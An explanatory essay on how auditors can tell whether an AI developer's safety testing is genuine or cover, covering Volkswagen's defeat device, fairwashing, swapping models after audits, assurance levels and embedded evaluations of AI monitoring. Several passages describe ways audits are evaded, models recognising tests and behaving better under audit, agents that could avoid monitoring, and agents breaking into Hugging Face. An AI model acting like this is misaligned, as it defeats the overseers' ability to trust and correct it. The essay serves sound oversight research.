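American prosecutors face a similar problem when a company breaks the law but points to its compliance programme as a reason for leniency. The US Department of Justice publishes guidance for them called *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The September 2024 edition sets out three questions:

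1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to work?
3. Does it work in practice?

To assess a compliance programme's design, prosecutors consider matters such as whether the company has assessed its risks and how employees can report problems. They judge good faith largely from things they can observe. They look at whether compliance staff can reach the board, how much funding those staff have, and whether managers lose pay for misconduct. They also ask whether the company spends much more on technology to find business opportunities than to detect risks. To learn whether the programme works, they look at how the company investigates misconduct and whether it fixes the causes.

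In 2012, before this guidance existed, the department declined to prosecute Morgan Stanley after one of the bank's managers in China evaded its internal controls. Prosecutors cited those controls and the bank's repeated training of the manager in anti-bribery law. Both were good evidence of effort, but training records are weaker evidence that a programme works, since this manager broke the rules anyway. Under the 2024 guidance, misconduct does not by itself show that a programme was ineffective, because no programme can prevent all misconduct.

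The guidance has no scoring formula, so two prosecutors could weigh the same evidence differently. Unlike auditors, prosecutors can demand documents, and a company that hopes to avoid charges has a strong reason to open its files.

### What fit and motive tests need and miss

Testing whether an activity fits its stated aim requires an aim precise enough to check. The judges in the whaling case had a plan with numbers, calculations and time limits. If Japan had promised only "to learn more about whales", almost any catch would have served that aim. An AI developer that says it runs its biology tests "to better understand model risks" would be similarly hard to fault.

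An organisation could also choose an aim that is too modest. The whaling judges didn't ask whether Japan's aims were worth pursuing. If a developer says that its test battery measures textbook knowledge of biology, a textbook quiz fits that aim. An auditor should therefore also compare the stated aim with the company's public claims, because a quiz can't support a claim that the model would be of little use to someone building a weapon.

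Fit tests don't separate dishonesty from incompetence. Sincere testers who forget to give the model tools will fail, and so will a company that leaves the tools out deliberately. An auditor who only needs to decide whether to rely on the test battery can treat both cases the same, but shouldn't call the battery a pretext on this evidence.

A well-designed routine can also pass a fit test when managers run it for some other reason, just as ethics boards approved Merck's trial. The earlier argument about motive covers whether such a reason should count against a safety test that works.

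Tests of motive need evidence from inside the organisation, such as private messages, testimony, or records that allow a comparison between similar cases. Someone also has to decide whose motive counts. That was easy with the lone trooper in *Wells*, but it is harder in a company, where a cynical email from a sales manager may show only what that manager thinks. A test of motive would also clear the sincere testers who forgot the tools, even if their battery of tests detects very little.

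### Using the tests without a subpoena

An auditor without subpoena power, the legal authority to demand documents or testimony, can usually see only what the developer agrees to show. The whaling test is the easiest to apply under these conditions because the judges never heard directly from the Japanese scientists who designed JARPA II. They worked mainly from the research plan, the catch figures and expert testimony, and they counted gaps that Japan could not explain against it.

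Suppose the invented developer says that its biology battery should detect a model that can complete a dangerous laboratory-planning task in 2 percent of attempts. Its test plan calls for 150 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 2 percent success rate has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 150 attempts. But according to the logs, the testers made only 10 attempts, which lowers that chance to about 18 percent. If none of the 10 succeeded, that is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

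The auditor would ask why the testers stopped at 10 attempts. A manager might answer that 10 is enough, but then she would have to explain why the plan called for 150. She might instead say that the team ran out of computing time. That could be true, but an honest developer would then run the remaining attempts or weaken its claim about the model. If the developer does neither, and keeps the same plan and claim for the next model, its position starts to resemble Japan's. The auditor can reach this conclusion without knowing what the manager wanted.

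An auditor can also apply the inventory test with little access. The main evidence is a written procedure that was in force before testing began. The auditor would check who can change the questions, the harness or the computing budget, and whether anyone can do so after seeing an early score. The danger in safety testing is usually that testers search too little, not too much as in police work. A good procedure should therefore set a minimum that staff can't reduce on their own, while leaving them free to test further when something worries them.

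To use the employment test, an auditor needs records from several models. Suppose the developer spent at least ten days testing each of its first nine models but only three on the tenth, its most valuable product. The manager says the biology specialists were unavailable. The auditor finds that the same specialists were away during testing of an earlier, minor model, and that the developer delayed that release until they came back. The excuse looks weak, because the company behaved differently when less money was at stake. There may still be a good explanation, such as a new automated test that does the specialists' work, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion.

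Without a subpoena, the auditor can't force the developer to answer. But the auditor can refuse to approve the routine, or can report that the developer gave no adequate reason for the change. A separate question is whether an audit should presume that a documented routine is adequate until someone produces evidence against it.

An auditor could also use the Justice Department's questions about resources and authority. The developer could provide the testing team's budget, and testers could say in interviews whether they have ever delayed a launch. The auditor could compare how much computing power staff use to improve the model for customers with how much they use to bring out its dangerous abilities. A large difference wouldn't prove bad faith, since product work may need more computing. But if engineers give the model good tools for commercial use and none for safety tests, the developer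 should be able to explain why.

An auditor probably can't repeat what Hill, Ross and colleagues did with Merck's documents, because a developer is unlikely to volunteer messages in which managers admit that a test is for show, and careful managers don't write them. The manager who keeps the computing budget small to hold scores down would pass the inventory test, because she wrote the standard procedure and her staff follow it. Comparisons with earlier models would also miss her if the budget had always been small. The whaling test could reveal the mismatch between her budget and the test battery's stated aim, but it couldn't show that she intended the mismatch. A subpoena might not show that either if she is the only person who knows.

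## What records can and cannot prove about purpose

Without a subpoena, an auditor works mostly from records such as test logs, signed approvals and release dates. A record is evidence that a testing routine is genuine only if a developer using the routine as cover would be less likely to have that record. The auditor can use probability theory to work out how much such a record should change their mind.

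### Weighing a record

Suppose that, before opening any files, an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the invented developer's biology battery is cover. All the figures in this calculation are invented. The odds that the battery is cover are 1 to 4, or 0.25. For each new record, the auditor multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding that record if the battery is cover, divided by the probability of finding it if the battery is genuine.

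The paperwork is complete. The auditor expects complete paperwork from 95 percent of genuine routines and 90 percent of those kept as cover, so the chance of cover falls only from 20 percent to 19 percent. Gaps would have been more informative because they are twice as likely if the routine is cover (10 percent against 5). They would have raised the chance of cover to 33 percent.

The auditor then looks at failed tests, those in which a model crossed the threshold. The table shows three possible findings from the release history, each combined with the complete paperwork. Its simplifying assumption is that failed tests are equally common at both kinds of developer.

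| Release history | Likely if genuine | Likely if cover | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failed test ever delayed a release | 10% | 70% | 7 | 62% |
| Failed tests led only to short, cheap delays | 60% | 27% | 0.45 | 10% |
| A failed test led to a costly delay | 30% | 3% | 0.1 | 2% |

Evidence of good faith is stronger the harder it is for an insincere developer to produce. Complete paperwork is weak evidence because a compliance team can produce it whatever the managers intend. Managers who test only for show would have to give up revenue to have a costly delay on record, so such a delay is much stronger evidence. Similarly, evidence of bad faith is weaker the more often it also appears in the records of genuine developers. A genuine developer might never have delayed a release because its engineers always added safeguards in time, and the more common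 this is, the less an absence of delays suggests bad faith.

A record can become weaker evidence once developers know what auditors look for. If some developers using tests as cover staged costly delays, raising the share of that group with such a delay from 3 percent to 15 percent, an auditor who saw one would be left with an 11 percent chance that the tests were cover. The result also depends on the auditor's starting estimate. An auditor who began with a 50 percent chance of cover would end at 87 percent after seeing a history of ignored failures and at 9 percent after seeing a costly delay.

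Auditors can also go wrong by counting one piece of evidence several times. They can multiply the ratios only if, among developers of the same kind, having one record doesn't make another more likely. Ten complete documents, each with a ratio of 0.95, would appear to lower the chance that the testing is cover from 20 percent to about 13. But if the same compliance team wrote all ten, the other nine add almost no evidence beyond the first.

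The calculation also leaves out routines that staff follow out of habit. Those might never delay a release either, so part of the 62 percent could reflect a developer that doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If no model has ever crossed the threshold, none of the three histories applies, and the auditor's estimate stays near 19 percent. It might be slightly higher, because a developer that wants cover has a reason to choose tests its models will pass.

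### Purpose as part of a plan

The likelihoods in the table are guesses about what developers with different aims would do. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) shows how to derive such behaviour from the aim itself. The paper is about privacy rules, such as those that let American hospitals use patients' records only for treatment and a few other purposes. It defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chooses it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

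An action done for a purpose has to contribute something to the goal, but it doesn't have to succeed or be the only way to get there. A doctor who needs either a scan or a specialist's opinion, and chooses the scan, still orders it for the purpose of diagnosis. But if the rest of the doctor's plan would work just as well without the scan, the scan is redundant and not for that purpose.

Their main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He sends a patient's record to his own practice and says he needed a diagnosis, but an auditor suspects that he wanted the fee. The auditor describes his situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who makes decisions one step at a time under uncertainty. It consists of:

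- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is readable"
- a set of actions, such as sending the record
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- a reward for each action in each state, which measures how well it serves the purpose
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

A strategy assigns an action to every state, and the best strategies give the highest expected total discounted reward. In the example, the doctor can make a diagnosis directly from the X-ray 90 percent of the time. Otherwise he must send the X-ray to his practice, whose test succeeds 80 percent of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12.

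With a discount factor of 0.9, diagnosing a readable X-ray at once is worth 12, while sending it away first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 10.8. If the X-ray is unreadable, sending it away is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12, or 8.64, and doing nothing is worth zero. A doctor who plans only for treatment therefore sends away the unreadable X-rays and keeps the readable ones.

The audit procedure compares the doctor's log with this plan:

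1. The auditor checks that the logged sequence of events is possible in the model.
2. The auditor calculates the highest value the doctor could achieve from each state.
3. If a logged action was worth less than that, it wasn't part of a best plan for treatment.
4. If an action brought no further benefit and the doctor could simply have stopped, it was redundant.

A log that fails any of these checks refutes the claim that the doctor acted only for treatment. For example, he broke the rule if he sent a readable X-ray, but if the X-ray was unreadable, the audit is inconclusive, because he might have sent the same record for the fee. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone followed such a rule, since some other purpose could usually explain the same actions.

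They add that this matters little, because a doctor whose log passes is at least behaving as he should. That is less reassuring in a safety audit, because people want to rely on it for future releases and for work that nobody logged. A longer log can help, since a doctor who wants fees will probably have a chance eventually to send a readable X-ray, and only then do the two purposes call for different actions. An AI developer's easy releases are like the unreadable X-rays. The informative cases are those in which a safety test stood in the way of something the company wanted.

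The procedure can sometimes prove that a person did not act for a forbidden purpose. If no plan for profit could have led to the actions in the log, the doctor wasn't planning for profit. Similarly, a developer that held back its most valuable model for two months wasn't planning only for early sales. It might still have been planning for a good reputation or a government contract, because a delay can serve those aims.

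### Applying the planning account to safety tests

Safety testers don't know whether their model is dangerous, whereas the doctor always knows whether he can read an X-ray. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extended the account to decisions made under such uncertainty by modeling a planner who sees only part of the situation.

The testers who stopped after 10 of their 150 planned attempts are an example. With the same invented figures as before, 2 percent of models are dangerous, a dangerous model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, and the losses are 100 for releasing a dangerous model and 5 for holding any model. If we also assume that a safe model never succeeds, 10 attempts without a success lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent. Releasing it at that point has an expected loss of about 1.6.

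Another 140 attempts would probably catch a dangerous model. They would reduce the expected loss to about 0.2, so they are worth about 1.5 units before subtracting their cost. If they cost a tenth of a unit, no optimal plan for limiting harm would produce a log that ends after 10 attempts. If they cost 3 units, the testers were right to stop.

The result depends heavily on the cost of further attempts, and the auditor may have to get that figure from the developer. A developer that can set the figure afterward can justify almost any amount of testing, so it would be safer to settle it before anyone has seen a score.

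Tschantz and colleagues similarly used their method in advance, simulating doctors with access to a regional store of medical records to find out when reading a record could count as treatment. If a typical patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up, reading that patient's record had to improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature would. A hospital could turn this into a rule against reading records without a specific reason to expect the patient. An AI developer could use the same kind of calculation to set the minimum amount of testing in its written procedure.

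The method also holds people to an unrealistic standard, as Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge, because people don't plan like an optimising computer. Sincere testers who overlook an easy improvement would fail the audit. The models also get large quickly. In the simulations, the model of a doctor who could remember only three previous steps needed 16,250 states, and checking one log took up to 70 minutes.

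Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people online to test whether their definition of "purpose" matched ordinary use, and analysed 187 responses. Participants read about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record with a specialist. Hospital policy allowed this only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95 percent said the case worker had followed the policy. When the plan was to save the hospital money but the treatment succeeded, 71 percent said the case worker had broken the policy, while 24 percent disagreed. Most people judged purpose by the plan rather than the result. However, the descriptions mentioned plans explicitly, which may have encouraged participants to think in terms of plans.

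By this ordinary standard, even the sincere testers who forgot to give their model any tools were testing for safety.

Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt offer a simpler account for data protection audits, in which a purpose is a business process. An auditor can then check whether an organisation uses data as the process requires, without guessing at anyone's plans. But this isn't much use against a process designed as cover, because a developer would pass the audit by following its own process.

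### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

A developer that knows how an audit works can arrange its record to satisfy the auditor. Volkswagen did this with the emissions tests for its diesel cars. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and the driver following a published speed profile. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that publishing the conditions makes testing transparent and fair, but also lets a manufacturer change how the car behaves during the test.

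IAV, an engineering company that worked for Volkswagen, later admitted what happened in a statement of facts agreed with the US Justice Department. In 2006, Volkswagen supervisors realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and attract enough buyers. Engineers at both companies then developed software that recognised the standard tests. They called it the "acoustic function" or "cycle beating", among other names, and travelled to the United States to check that it worked. Volkswagen's applications to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) included the required test results and a signed statement that it had tested the cars properly.

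Contag and colleagues reconstructed the software from engine code and technical documents. The software kept the emissions controls in their test setting until something ruled out a test. In later versions, it compared the time and distance driven with up to seven profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the trip no longer fit any of them, the software switched to the dirtier setting. It could mistake an ordinary trip for a test without harming the scheme, but the reverse mistake could have exposed it.

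The technical documents might not have alerted an auditor, because they described the function as a "customer-specific acoustic condition". Once Contag and colleagues knew what to look for, they searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential cheating device in 406.

The discovery began when Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third was generally at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the first two cars as Volkswagens. Both had met the limit on the laboratory test, and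 none of the three cars showed a fault code that might have explained the difference.

This was a small project. It had about $69,000 in funding, and "serendipity played a major role", according to slides from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work.

The difference between Volkswagen's road and laboratory emissions didn't prove that the company had meant to cheat. The British, French and German governments later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers claimed legal exemptions, some of which are valid, such as those for protecting an engine under strain. When nearly every manufacturer has the same gap, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is weak evidence of intent to cheat, although it is strong evidence that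 the laboratory test is a poor guide to pollution on the road.

After regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that some of its cars had a second engine setting meant to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. The criminal case then produced evidence about individuals, including a 2008 presentation on the software that an IAV manager used in a meeting with a Volkswagen manager, who approved using the software. That record had gaps, since the company also pleaded guilty to destroying documents, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

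An AI developer could do something similar without changing its model, for instance by putting stricter filters on the auditor's account. But AI models can also recognise tests without anyone having planned it. If a model behaves worse in ordinary use than in an audit, the auditor knows that the audit result is unreliable but still has to find out whether the developer arranged the difference.

### Fairwashing

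A company can also mislead auditors with a flattering explanation of a system the auditors can't inspect. Banks and courts use models too complicated for people to follow, so researchers build simpler models that imitate the decisions with readable rules. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates how a company that fears a fairness audit could abuse these simpler models. It defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

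Their program, LaundryML, searches through lists of if-then rules and gives each list a score, where lower is better:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. β sets how much weight the program gives to looking fair, and λ keeps the list short enough to read. The program returns many lists, and the company can show the auditor whichever it prefers. Aïvodji and colleagues tried the method on census data about income and criminal records from Florida, and found rule lists that closely matched an unfair model's decisions while appearing considerably fairer.

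An explanation of a model's decisions can match most of them and still hide a gap between groups. A hypothetical bank's model approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. An explanation that wrongly lists 10 of the rejected women as approved would show 30 approvals in each group, yet it would agree with the model on 90 of the 100 decisions. An auditor who saw only the overall agreement might be satisfied. Checking each group separately would reveal perfect agreement for the men but only 80 percent for the women.

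Explanations of single decisions can mislead too. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group but tells a rejected applicant that doubling his income would have got him the loan. The article cites Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), among others, as evidence that fairwashing is relatively easy.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice. They found that a misleading explanation built for one set of people can also justify later decisions about others, and that the attack can transfer between models.

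A developer's written safety argument is open to similar abuse. The developer could choose a summary that fits nine of ten test results and leaves out the worrying one. The auditor would then need to see all the results or test the model directly.

### Changing the model after the audit

Direct testing also has a weakness, because the company can change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit? (2024)* treats this as a game in which a platform shows the auditor a fair model, the auditor records its answers to a set of questions, and the platform then switches to a more accurate but possibly unfair model. The platform has to keep the recorded answers the same, because the auditor could ask those questions again, but it can change its answers to any other question.

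Such a platform could pass every repeat of the original audit, but a second source makes the manipulation harder to hide. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing (2023)* compares the answers given to the auditor with another source, which may itself contain errors, and checks whether the two disagree more than those errors would explain. The chance of detection depends on the type of manipulation, and in the experiments it was highest when the platform changed answers at random across the whole disadvantaged group.

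An auditor with access to only one interface has nothing to compare its answers with. A company that controls every answer and knows the standard can supply answers that meet it. The result then applies to the interface and may not hold for the system the public uses.

### What random, unannounced and private tests restore

Random selection prevents a developer from behaving well only where it expects an audit, but it works poorly when there are few decisions to choose from. Suppose a developer has made ten release decisions and ignored a failed test in two of them. An auditor who picks three decisions at random has only about a 53 percent chance of picking at least one of the two. With so few releases, it would be better to check every decision and use random samples for larger sets of records, such as individual test runs.

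Unannounced audits leave a developer less time to fill gaps in its logs or coach its staff. They wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because its software detected tests from how the car moved, whatever the date. The road measurements worked because the routes didn't match a driving pattern the software used to identify tests. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers it would add checks for cheating devices to its own testing, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions controls by testing the vehicle, without needing to read the software.

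Private tests keep the questions secret, so a developer can't train a model on them or write a filter for them. This can turn a weak record into a strong one. For example, the auditor of the biology battery, who put the chance of cover at 19 percent after reading the paperwork, might run a private test that supports the developer's low score in 80 percent of genuine cases but only 20 percent of cases of cover (these figures are also invented). A supportive result would lower the chance of cover to about 6 percent, and a contrary one would raise it to about 49 percent. The contrary result isn't conclusive because sincere testers may also have missed something.

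Auditors can keep their expectations secret as well as their questions. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge (2025)*, the auditor has private expectations about which answers a plausible model would give. A cheating platform would try to look fair while changing as few of its real answers as possible. Because it doesn't know what the auditor expects, its altered answers may fall outside what the auditor considers plausible.

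*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers (2026)* instead describes a method that lets auditors query a model while hiding their queries from the company. A company that wants to conceal unfairness then has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. These methods deal with fairness in automated decisions and may not work for dangerous-capability tests, in which a model might spend hours on one open-ended task and the company's own monitoring would normally record every step.

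Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. According to Contag and colleagues, new engine software for some Passats also began checking the angle of the steering wheel in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen. An AI developer that runs an auditor's test on its own servers can usually keep a copy of the questions, so the auditor may need new ones for the next model.

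## What auditors are allowed to see

Private tests and random samples work only on material an auditor can access, and the developer controls nearly all of that material. To learn why a company runs its tests and what managers do with the results, an auditor needs records and conversations from inside the company.

### Evidence that bears on purpose

Charnock and colleagues list infrastructure (such as monitoring systems and test environments), personnel, and documents as things evaluators can use at a developer. Infrastructure mostly shows whether a safeguard works. Evidence of the developer's purpose comes mainly from people and documents, and the developer could stage much of it.

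| Evidence | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and escalation records | Who approved a release, what they knew, and whether an alarm reached someone who could stop it | Managers decide by phone and write the record afterwards, or escalate only problems that are cheap to fix |
| Dropped or altered tests | Whether changes followed scores that the company disliked | Staff try a test informally, drop it before the official run, and say it was out of date |
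| Time and staff allotted | What the company gives up for the sake of testing | The team looks large on paper but spends most of its time on other work |
| Internal messages | How people explain decisions to one another | Staff move sensitive conversations to channels the auditor can't read |
| Interviews | How the work really happens, and what pressure testers feel | The company picks or coaches the interviewees, or they censor themselves |
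| Whistleblower reports | Facts that managers left out of the files | The informant has a grievance or saw only part of the story, and silence may mean fear |

Escalation records are most useful when they let an auditor follow one warning up through management. Suppose a tester at the invented developer reported a worrying biology score on Monday and a vice-president approved the release on Wednesday. From a Tuesday note that reads "discussed, risk acceptable", an auditor could not tell whether people had argued for three hours or not at all. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to read release checklists and decision records, then ask staff in several departments how decisions are made in practice. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could attend the meetings themselves. People may take more care when an evaluator is present, though they would find that hard to keep up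 for months.

Dates matter most when a developer drops a test. The developer may have a good reason, for example that the test's questions have leaked into the models' training data, but dropping the test that had given the highest score looks bad. The auditor can compare the date of the decision with the date of the new model's first score on that test. If the decision came first, the score can't have caused it, unless someone had tried the test unofficially beforehand.

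Internal messages are hard to fake in bulk because many people write them to one another over a long period. They become less informative once staff know that an auditor will read them, so the most informative ones date from before anyone planned an audit. Even a sincere developer has a reason to withhold them. Charnock and colleagues point out that courts can order companies to hand over material prepared for an audit, as a judge did when he made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A refusal to share messages is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it might seem.

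Interviews can reveal habits that nobody wrote down, and employees may tell an auditor on site about worries they haven't raised with management. A whistleblower can tell the auditor that a document is missing, which the auditor can't learn from documents alone. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for such reports and, at the highest level of audit, payments for them. An auditor would normally treat a report as a lead to investigate, not as proof, since one employee may have misunderstood a decision that others could explain.

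To stage all of this, a manager would have to make the log, the schedule, the computing records and the testers' memories agree with one another. That is much harder than producing a tidy file, which is why Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to combine all three kinds of access. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as standards for financial audits already allow. They also want someone independent to settle disputes about whether a justification is adequate.

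### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table below lists Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. In their terms, auditors with "white-box" access can inspect everything inside a model, those with "black-box" access can only send it prompts and read its answers, and "grey-box" access lies in between. They give the cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Access | Duration and cost | Can detect | Can't detect |
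|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model; written statements from the company; interviews with a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
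| 2. Moderate | Grey-box access; samples of test logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision; continuous access to relevant internal communications | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
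| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs; checks on computing hardware; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the second level could be ready by mid-2026. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

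Auditors at the second level gather their own evidence, but assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In one example conclusion for this level, the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed". That statement could be true of both developers with the same file, because the cynical one loses nothing by following the rule while its scores stay below the threshold. The same auditors would have a good chance of catching the cynical developer if it had run the tests six times and reported only the lowest score.

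A company could also mislead auditors at the lower levels without telling a lie. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an audit can be right about what it examined and wrong about the company:

- The auditors examine the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so that the model in use no longer matches the one the auditors tested.
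- Each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't.
- The public product has strong security while the systems that store the model have weak security.

Auditors reportedly often make such mistakes unintentionally, by examining whatever is easiest to read. A company that wanted cover would only have to make its flagship model easier to read than anything else.

The third level is the first at which auditors would routinely see internal communications, where they could expect to come across a manager's reasons. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. They designed the fourth level for such cases, including a possible agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. The deceptions they list for that level all involve hidden facts, such as a secret training run or a model with its safeguards removed. The manager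 who keeps the testing budget small to hold scores down hides no such fact, so even a fourth-level audit might not reveal her reason.

### Working inside the company

Embedded assessment is the main way auditors might get beyond the first level. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, offer the most detailed design so far. They break it into seven choices: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and to whom they take serious concerns.

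Under one proposal, evaluators would start with the risks from a developer's own use of AI. They would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to give a specific reason. The evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions.

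How a developer responds to an audit report may be better evidence of its purpose in testing than the report itself. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to make a senior employee formally responsible for its response and to publish a plan showing which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if that failed. Evaluators who stayed on could check whether a fix worked and lasted, and see how the developer responds to bad news, including problems it didn't choose to look for.

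A permanent presence also prevents the developer from choosing when it is inspected. One-off visits are the easiest to arrange, but a company can schedule them for a quiet month. Unannounced visits and resident inspectors both avoid this problem. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't process animals for food unless a federal inspector is there. Inspectors who share an office with a company's staff for years may grow too close to them, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that inspectors based elsewhere review the findings from time to time.

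Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause could reassure nervous developers by letting them withdraw before evaluators publish. This would protect an honest company from an unfair surprise, but it would also make pretext harder to detect, because the public would see only the assessments that developers had been content to finish. The researchers also see a problem with voluntary schemes in general, which expose willing companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that stay out.

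### The first engagements

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote evaluator would probably have missed it. The published account covers how well the monitors detect bad behaviour. It doesn't mention any check of how staff respond to alarms, which matters most for judging whether the monitoring is meant to improve safety or to serve as cover.

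OpenAI received its first embedded investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, came for two days. OpenAI later agreed to two more visits so they could clear up questions from earlier drafts of their report, for a total of six days. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when they saw limitations in the first.

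The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. At five seconds an entry, one person working eight hours a day would need about 208 days to read the message board alone, and the team had 18 person-days on site. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in a comment quoted by the magazine Mother Jones that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' access was deep by the standards of the time, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data, and they depended on OpenAI for much of the raw evidence.

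One researcher each from METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They found several ways agents could have avoided monitoring or security limits. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

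OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring review, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose any redactions on their own. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether anything had been removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

All this work covered what agents had done or whether safeguards caught them, so the weaknesses it found are little evidence of either company's purpose. Both companies let in people likely to find faults, which counts somewhat in their favour because a company testing only for show would rather avoid that risk. It counts for less where the company could keep the details private.

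### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them say the company linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him the dismissal was about how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody had told him what he did wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that the industry was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

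Balesni's account is similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He said the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext and invited OpenAI to send the three researchers any specific concerns. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers said in an open letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

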